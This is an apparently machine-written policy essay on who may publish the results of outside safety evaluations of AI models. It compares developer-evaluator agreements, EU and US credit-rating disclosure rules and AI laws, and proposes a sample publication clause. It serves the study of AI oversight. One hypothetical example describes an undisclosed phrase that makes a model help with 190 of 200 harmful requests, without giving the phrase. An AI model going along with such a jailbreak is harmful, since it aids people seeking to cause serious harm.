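| Arrangement | Right to publish | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | None unless a contract grants it | Depends on the contract |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | Public summary or redacted report, but no clear right if the company objects | Sensitive information |
| Canadian guidance | None | Depends on the contract |
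| Anthropic, first tier | Only with approval | The whole report |
| Anthropic, second and third tiers | Yes | Redacted passages, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Two reports, whether or not the findings are favourable | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by staff |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Yes, for released models | Results on internal-only models and other non-public information |

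### A sample clause

A contract could combine the five parts in terms like these. The "Referee" is an outside body, such as a university or a government institute, that neither party controls.

> (1) Before testing begins, the Evaluator will enter the test in a public register, listing the Developer, the questions, what counts as a failure, and a final publication date no more than 120 days away. (2) The Evaluator will publish its report, whatever the result, on the day the Developer releases the model or on the final date, whichever comes first. (3) The Evaluator will send its results to the Referee as it obtains them. (4) The Developer will have ten working days to comment on a draft. It may point out errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone cause serious harm, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. (5)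 If the parties disagree about a removal, the Referee will decide, and the passage will stay out until then. The report will mark each removal and explain how it affects the conclusions. If a result is itself dangerous to publish, the Referee may reduce it to "pass" or "fail". (6) If the Developer ends or narrows the test, the Evaluator will publish what it found and what it could not test. (7) The parties may not change these terms without the Referee's consent. If the Evaluator does not publish on time, the Referee will.

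The promise is binding mainly because of the third and seventh terms. A lawsuit over an unpublished report could take years, but a referee that already has the results can simply publish them. However, this arrangement gives another organization the developer's secrets, which it could leak.

Suppose the evaluator registers a test of 200 harmful requests, and the model fails if it helps with more than 10 of them.

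Suppose the result is good. The model helps with three requests, or 1.5%, and the report appears on the day of release. Luck could have affected the result, but the evaluator's 95% confidence interval, about 0.5% to 4.3%, is still below the 5% limit. The developer may add other flattering scores to its announcement, but readers can check the register to see which test it had committed to. The developer has given up very little by promising to publish, and the promise has made its result more believable.

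Suppose the result is bad and the model helps with 30 requests. The developer shows that six of the answers were harmless, so the evaluator corrects the figure to 24, or 12%, but the model still fails. The developer retrains it, and the evaluator tries 200 new requests and finds three harmful answers. The report includes both figures, so customers learn that the released model passed and that it needed late repairs. If the developer shelves the model instead, the report still appears on the final date. If the developer persuades the evaluator to drop the report, the referee publishes the results.

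*The result is too hazardous to print in full.* The evaluator finds that adding a certain phrase makes the model help with 190 of the 200 requests. The report gives the figure and the verdict but leaves out the phrase and the model's answers. The referee gets the full text, and so does the developer, which needs it to repair the model. This follows the Canadian advice on separate versions for different readers.

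The third case is harder if people have already downloaded the model. The developer can't repair those copies, and a figure of 95% would tell attackers that the phrase is worth looking for. The referee could allow only the word "fail" to be published. That would still warn customers, and the decision to withhold the rest would be made by someone with no stake in the model's sales.

### How developers could respond

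#### Refusing access

A developer that can't veto a report may refuse the evaluator access, just as compulsory publication in the earlier models discouraged firms from testing. A developer will sometimes accept an evaluator it can't veto, as Anthropic did in its agreement with METR, but Anthropic was under unusual public pressure and kept its veto over first-tier evaluators.

In the earlier example, developers blocked five of 20 reports, so the public saw 15. If evaluators insist on the clause and six developers refuse to be tested, the public sees only 14. But if evaluators also publish a list of the developers that refused, readers know which six to ask about. Those six developers lose the chance to learn about their models' flaws from the evaluators, which could be a serious loss.

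Evaluators could reduce that loss by offering private advice as a separate service. The developer could keep the advice secret but couldn't publicly cite the work as evidence of safety. Goodfire's work at OpenAI might fit better as private advice than under a publication clause.

A developer has more reason to refuse the clause if another evaluator offers easier terms. If only one evaluator adopts the clause, the developer may give access to a competitor instead, so standard terms like those Brundage and colleagues proposed would matter more than one good contract.

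#### Cancelling midway

Embedded evaluators work on the developer's systems, so the developer may be able to see that a test is going badly before it finishes. In METR's early 2026 assessment, a company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the non-public information METR would include. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end. Nothing suggests that a fifth company left, but readers couldn't know if one had.

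METR acknowledges this weakness. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR needed good relations with them and let that affect some decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its conclusions. A registered protocol makes it harder to leave out the most important results, because the evaluator has already promised to report them.

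Under the clause, a developer can still switch off access, but it can't prevent publication. If it stops the test after 60 requests and the model has helped with 12, readers learn both numbers. If it stops before the evaluator has any results, readers still learn that it agreed to a test and then ended it. Some cancellations will have innocent causes, such as a security incident, and the developer can explain them in the report.

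#### Asking for a narrower test

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer can test its model first, offer the evaluator only the topics on which the model does well, and then promise to publish every result.

Suppose a model would fail on four of ten topics. If the developer chooses five topics from the other six, the evaluator will honestly report a perfect score. If the evaluator instead chose five of the ten at random, the chance of a perfect score would be 6/252, or about 2.4%. Choosing the topics can therefore matter more than controlling the report.

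*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's agreements. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview and approves the members of Transluce's team. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, but METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run and the agreed access.

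The sixth term of the clause applies only after the parties have registered a test, so it can't widen a test that was narrow from the start. Evaluators can publish a standard list of topics, along with what each developer let them test. Transluce's promise to report declined requests would also help. If OpenAI declined a request for a particular model or set of records, readers could at least ask why.

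## Laws that take publication out of the rated party's hands

The publication rights that METR and Apollo won still depend on a developer's consent. Laws don't need that consent, but they differ in what they require. A law may require a firm to take a test, or only require a firm that has taken one to disclose that fact, give the result to a regulator, or publish it. Wales requires restaurants to be inspected and to display their grade. The rules on credit ratings and AI models mostly require less.

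### Europe's list of preliminary ratings

An issuer shopping for a credit rating often asks several agencies for a *preliminary rating*, an early indication of the grade its bond would get. It then hires the agency it likes best. A 2009 European Union regulation required agencies to disclose the structured products that issuers had submitted for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hired another agency. A 2013 amendment extended this requirement to all issuers and all kinds of debt.

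For years these disclosures were of little use. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), found that agencies disagreed about what counted as a preliminary rating and published their disclosures at different times, and that some put them behind a registration page. ESMA admitted in its consultation paper, *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2021), that the data were too inconsistent to measure how common ratings shopping was.

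ESMA's *Guidelines on Disclosure Requirements for Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* (2022) set a standard format. On the first Wednesday of each month, every agency publishes a free list of the issuers and bonds it reviewed, with the name, any identifying code, the asset type and the date for each. Entries stay on the list for five years. The duty still applied in January 2026, when Capital Intelligence Ratings last updated its *Initial Reviews and Preliminary Ratings* page.

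The list leaves out the grade. A respondent to ESMA's consultation suggested adding it, but ESMA made no change. An investor can therefore learn that one agency reviewed a bond and another rated it, but not whether the first agency proposed a lower grade or was just slower or more expensive.

In theory that could be enough. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, issuers stop shopping for ratings once investors can see which agencies they approached, because investors assume the worst about any rating an issuer doesn't show. But investors have to know before they buy, and an agency may delay listing a bond for confidentiality until after another agency has published a rating. In ESMA's example, an agency reviews a bond on 15 March and a competitor rates it on 25 May. The first agency then has until 30 June to add the bond to its list, which comes out in July. Investors who bought the bond in May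 would find out too late. If no other agency ever publishes a rating, the guidelines set no deadline for listing the bond.

The rating agencies' trade association, EACRA (2021), pointed out another gap. Companies often make takeovers through newly created firms with names like "BidCo" or "TopCo", and readers can't tell from an entry under such a name which business the deal concerns.

An issuer may also be able to learn its likely grade without appearing on a list. An assessment counts as a preliminary rating only if the agency uses its normal rating symbols. Agencies sell rating ranges and rough estimates based on a company's accounts, and EACRA argued that these aren't preliminary ratings. It said the same of private ratings, which the EU regulation exempts. Several of its members let a client publish a private rating later, within a period set by contract, so an issuer could buy three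 and publish the best. ESMA's final definition doesn't mention private ratings.

EACRA had a reasonable case for keeping some of this work secret. A company may want a private rating to check what its bank has told it, or to see how a possible takeover would affect its credit. Publishing such requests would reveal its plans. But these innocent uses make it harder to interpret a company's failure to disclose a rating, just as untested firms make silence harder to interpret in Dye's model.

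### The American proposal

In October 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed putting the duty on the issuer instead. The advantage is that the issuer knows every agency it approached, while an agency knows only about its own contact with the issuer.

The SEC's draft rule would require an issuer to disclose any final rating it had obtained and not used, and whether it had obtained preliminary ratings, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Amends Rules Related to Credit Rating Agencies* (2009). An SEC speech explained that the issuer would have to disclose a preliminary rating when a different agency gave the final one. The draft also covered some ways around the rule. A preliminary rating counted even if it was for a general deal structure that no particular issuer had yet adopted, or if the issuer had since changed the bond, according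 to the text printed with the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (2009).

The proposal stalled. The SEC's records show meetings about it with Moody's and S&P in early 2010. That July, Congress abolished Rule 436(g), which had protected agencies from being sued as experts when a company quoted their ratings in its offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote their ratings, which would have made it hard to require companies to describe them there. *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure* (Ronchetti, 2017) reports that the SEC had still not made the rule final by December 2017.

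### Whether shopping fell in Europe

As a more direct remedy, the EU has also required issuers of structured products since 2013 to obtain at least two ratings from different agencies. This makes ratings shopping less effective but doesn't end it, because an issuer with three ratings can still publish the best two. If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, the average of the best two of three ratings will be too high by an expected 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for the best one alone.

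In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of shopping in the prices of 12,469 tranches of European structured products. They compared the *spread*, the extra interest an issuer pays over a benchmark rate, before the financial crisis and after the reforms. Investors who suspect that an issuer is hiding a rating should demand a higher spread on a tranche with fewer published ratings. The percentages below are converted from the paper's estimates, which adjust for credit rating, size and asset type.

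| Difference in spread | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more ratings, compared with one | 19% lower | 3% lower (could be chance) |
| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Agencies agree, compared with disagree | 19% higher | 1% lower (could be chance) |

Karimov and colleagues take the last row as a sign that investors stopped worrying about catering, and the middle row as a sign that investors still suspect issuers of hiding a third rating. The top row suggests that investors became less suspicious of single ratings, except for the safest tranches, those rated AAA, where having more than one rating still went with a spread about 17% lower.

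The evidence on shopping is indirect, since a third rating would reassure investors even if nobody were hiding a bad one. The researchers also acknowledge they can't separate the effect of the reforms from the effect of what investors learned in the crisis.

About a fifth of the tranches from 2014 to 2018 had only one rating in these data, despite the law. The EU leaves enforcement to national authorities, and poor enforcement probably explains some of these cases. But the data cover only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so a tranche with one rating from them and a second from a smaller agency would appear to have only one.

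The study tests the reforms as a package, and its data end four years before ESMA standardized the lists of preliminary ratings, so it can't show whether those lists have reduced shopping.

### How a list could make agencies more generous

Ronchetti analyses a side effect of revealing that a review took place. Her model has only one agency, so issuers can't shop around. Investors don't know whether the agency is skilled. The agency gives each project a free preliminary rating, and the owner then decides whether to pay for an official one. Investors fund only projects with a good official rating.

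In one of the paper's examples, 35% of projects are good and the agency has an even chance of being skilled. An unskilled agency can't judge a project at the preliminary stage, and its official rating is right three times out of four. When contacts are secret, it avoids risk by giving every project a bad preliminary rating. The owners leave, and investors never learn that the agency reviewed anything, so its reputation doesn't change.

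If the agency has to list its contacts, investors can see which projects it reviewed that never got a rating. A skilled agency would turn away only the 65% that are bad, while an unskilled one would turn away all of them. An abandoned project therefore lowers investors' estimate of the chance that the agency is skilled from 50% to 39%. Because the unskilled agency now loses some reputation by turning every project away, it does better, with the fee in this example, by giving every project a good preliminary rating and collecting the fee for the official one.

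| Per 100 projects | Contacts secret | Contacts disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects funded | 17.5 | 30.6 |
| Good projects abandoned | 17.5 | 4.4 |
| Bad projects funded | 0 | 8.1 |

Ronchetti concludes that disclosure may help in a recession, when society cares more about funding good projects, and do harm in a boom. In the model, disclosure can push an unskilled agency only towards good preliminary ratings. It does so only for some combinations of the fee and the share of good projects, so the effect is possible but not certain. Similarly, if a public register showed which developers had walked away from an AI evaluator after an early result, the evaluator might start giving more encouraging early results.

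### The EU's code for AI models

The EU's AI Act regulates the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. A developer that signs it must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model that could cause large-scale harm. The developer can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

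The developer chooses the evaluator and then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer attaches the outside evaluators' reports as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, but it usually wrote those agreements itself. The AI Office can demand documents under separate powers in the Act, but it has to know what to ask for.

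The public is entitled only to a summary of the report, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code is also vague about how good the outside test has to be. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, while at the highest they can examine and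 retrain it. The paper suggests that the lowest level may be enough for a minor update, and that a model with far greater abilities needs the highest. Unless regulators adopt a scale like this, a developer could meet the requirement with a brief test that was unlikely to find much.

The code gives its strongest publication right to researchers who test a model after its release. A developer that signs the code agrees not to retaliate against these researchers for publishing, if they act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. That policy normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. Software researchers set similar deadlines themselves, but here the developer has accepted the deadline in advance.

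### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire an outside evaluator, but a developer that uses one must say so in its report, which makes secret hiring harder. A developer that fears a bad finding can avoid hiring an evaluator, but its report will then show that no outsider was involved. The developer still writes the summary, and the evaluator gets no right to publish its own version. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state's attorney general can act if a summary badly misrepresents what the evaluator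 found.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. To remove an embarrassing result, a company would therefore need to give a reason it could defend if the attorney general later read the original.

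If only the developer's own staff can use a model, the developer instead sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing results for such models, so the state agency may be the only outsider that learns anything about them.

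The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 and likewise doesn't require outside evaluation. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
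|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Normally required | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Optional |
| Who picks the evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What the regulator receives | Report on each model, with evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Broadly as in California, with faster incident reports |
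| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary to deal with the risks | Risk plan and a summary of assessments for each new model | Broadly as in California |
| What the developer can keep out | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and security matters, with reasons | Broadly as in California |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

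The American penalties are small for companies with revenue in the billions. A $1 million fine won't deter a developer from withholding a bad result if publishing it would lose the company a $50 million contract, though the prospect of being caught breaking the law might.

Two California bills from 2025 addressed auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers could use a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm the certified model caused. In that form, the bill would have recreated a problem from bond ratings, because developers would choose among competing certifiers and a certificate would have legal value even if no customer believed it, much as a generous rating is useful to an insurer that doubts it.

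In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. A company that suppressed its auditor's report would face criticism only if someone found out.

### Telling a regulator or telling everyone

A developer can give a regulator details that it could not publish, such as the exact method for getting past a model's safeguards. A regulator can also read reports from several developers and notice a flaw they share. How much this improves safety depends on what the regulator can do with the information. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services block a model, even if the summary it receives is alarming.

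Buyers gain from a confidential report only if the regulator acts on it. Suppose that models' values to a buyer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that no developer publishes its results. If the regulator just files the reports, buyers pay 0.5 for every model, and the average squared error of that price is 0.083. If the regulator keeps every model worth less than 0.2 off the market, buyers can pay 0.6 and the error falls to 0.053, but they still can't tell a model worth 0.25 from one worth 0.95.

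Reporting to a regulator could also lead developers to publish voluntarily. If buyers know that every developer has had to submit a result, a developer that stays silent can't pretend it was never tested, and unraveling should follow. Drug companies, however, had to give the FDA their antidepressant trials and still left most of the unfavourable ones unpublished. Doctors generally didn't know which trials existed, so they couldn't tell which results were missing. A regulator could prevent that by publishing a list of the reports it holds, as ESMA requires of rating agencies, in time for buyers to use it.

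Publication helps people whom no regulator represents, such as a hospital choosing between two models or a researcher who wants to repeat a test. It also lets outsiders check whether the regulator did its job. But a published finding can go out of date, like the old stickers on English restaurants. Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. This would matter more for a published audit than for one that only experts read.

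Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify keeping the whole result from the public, though it is the usual argument for reporting only to a regulator. Developers can protect many of their secrets by controlling what evaluators take away. Charnock and colleagues list methods that other industries use, including temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and records of who opened which file. None of these requires giving the developer a veto over the conclusions. Their list of security risks also includes damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. Developers have good reason to fear that damage, but a law that protected them from it would help them suppress bad results.

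A regulator with a complete set of confidential results can also publish totals. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, without identifying the companies. If a regulator did the same for test results and reported that three models in ten had failed, no developer would lose a trade secret, and buyers who had read nothing into a missing result could lower their offers.
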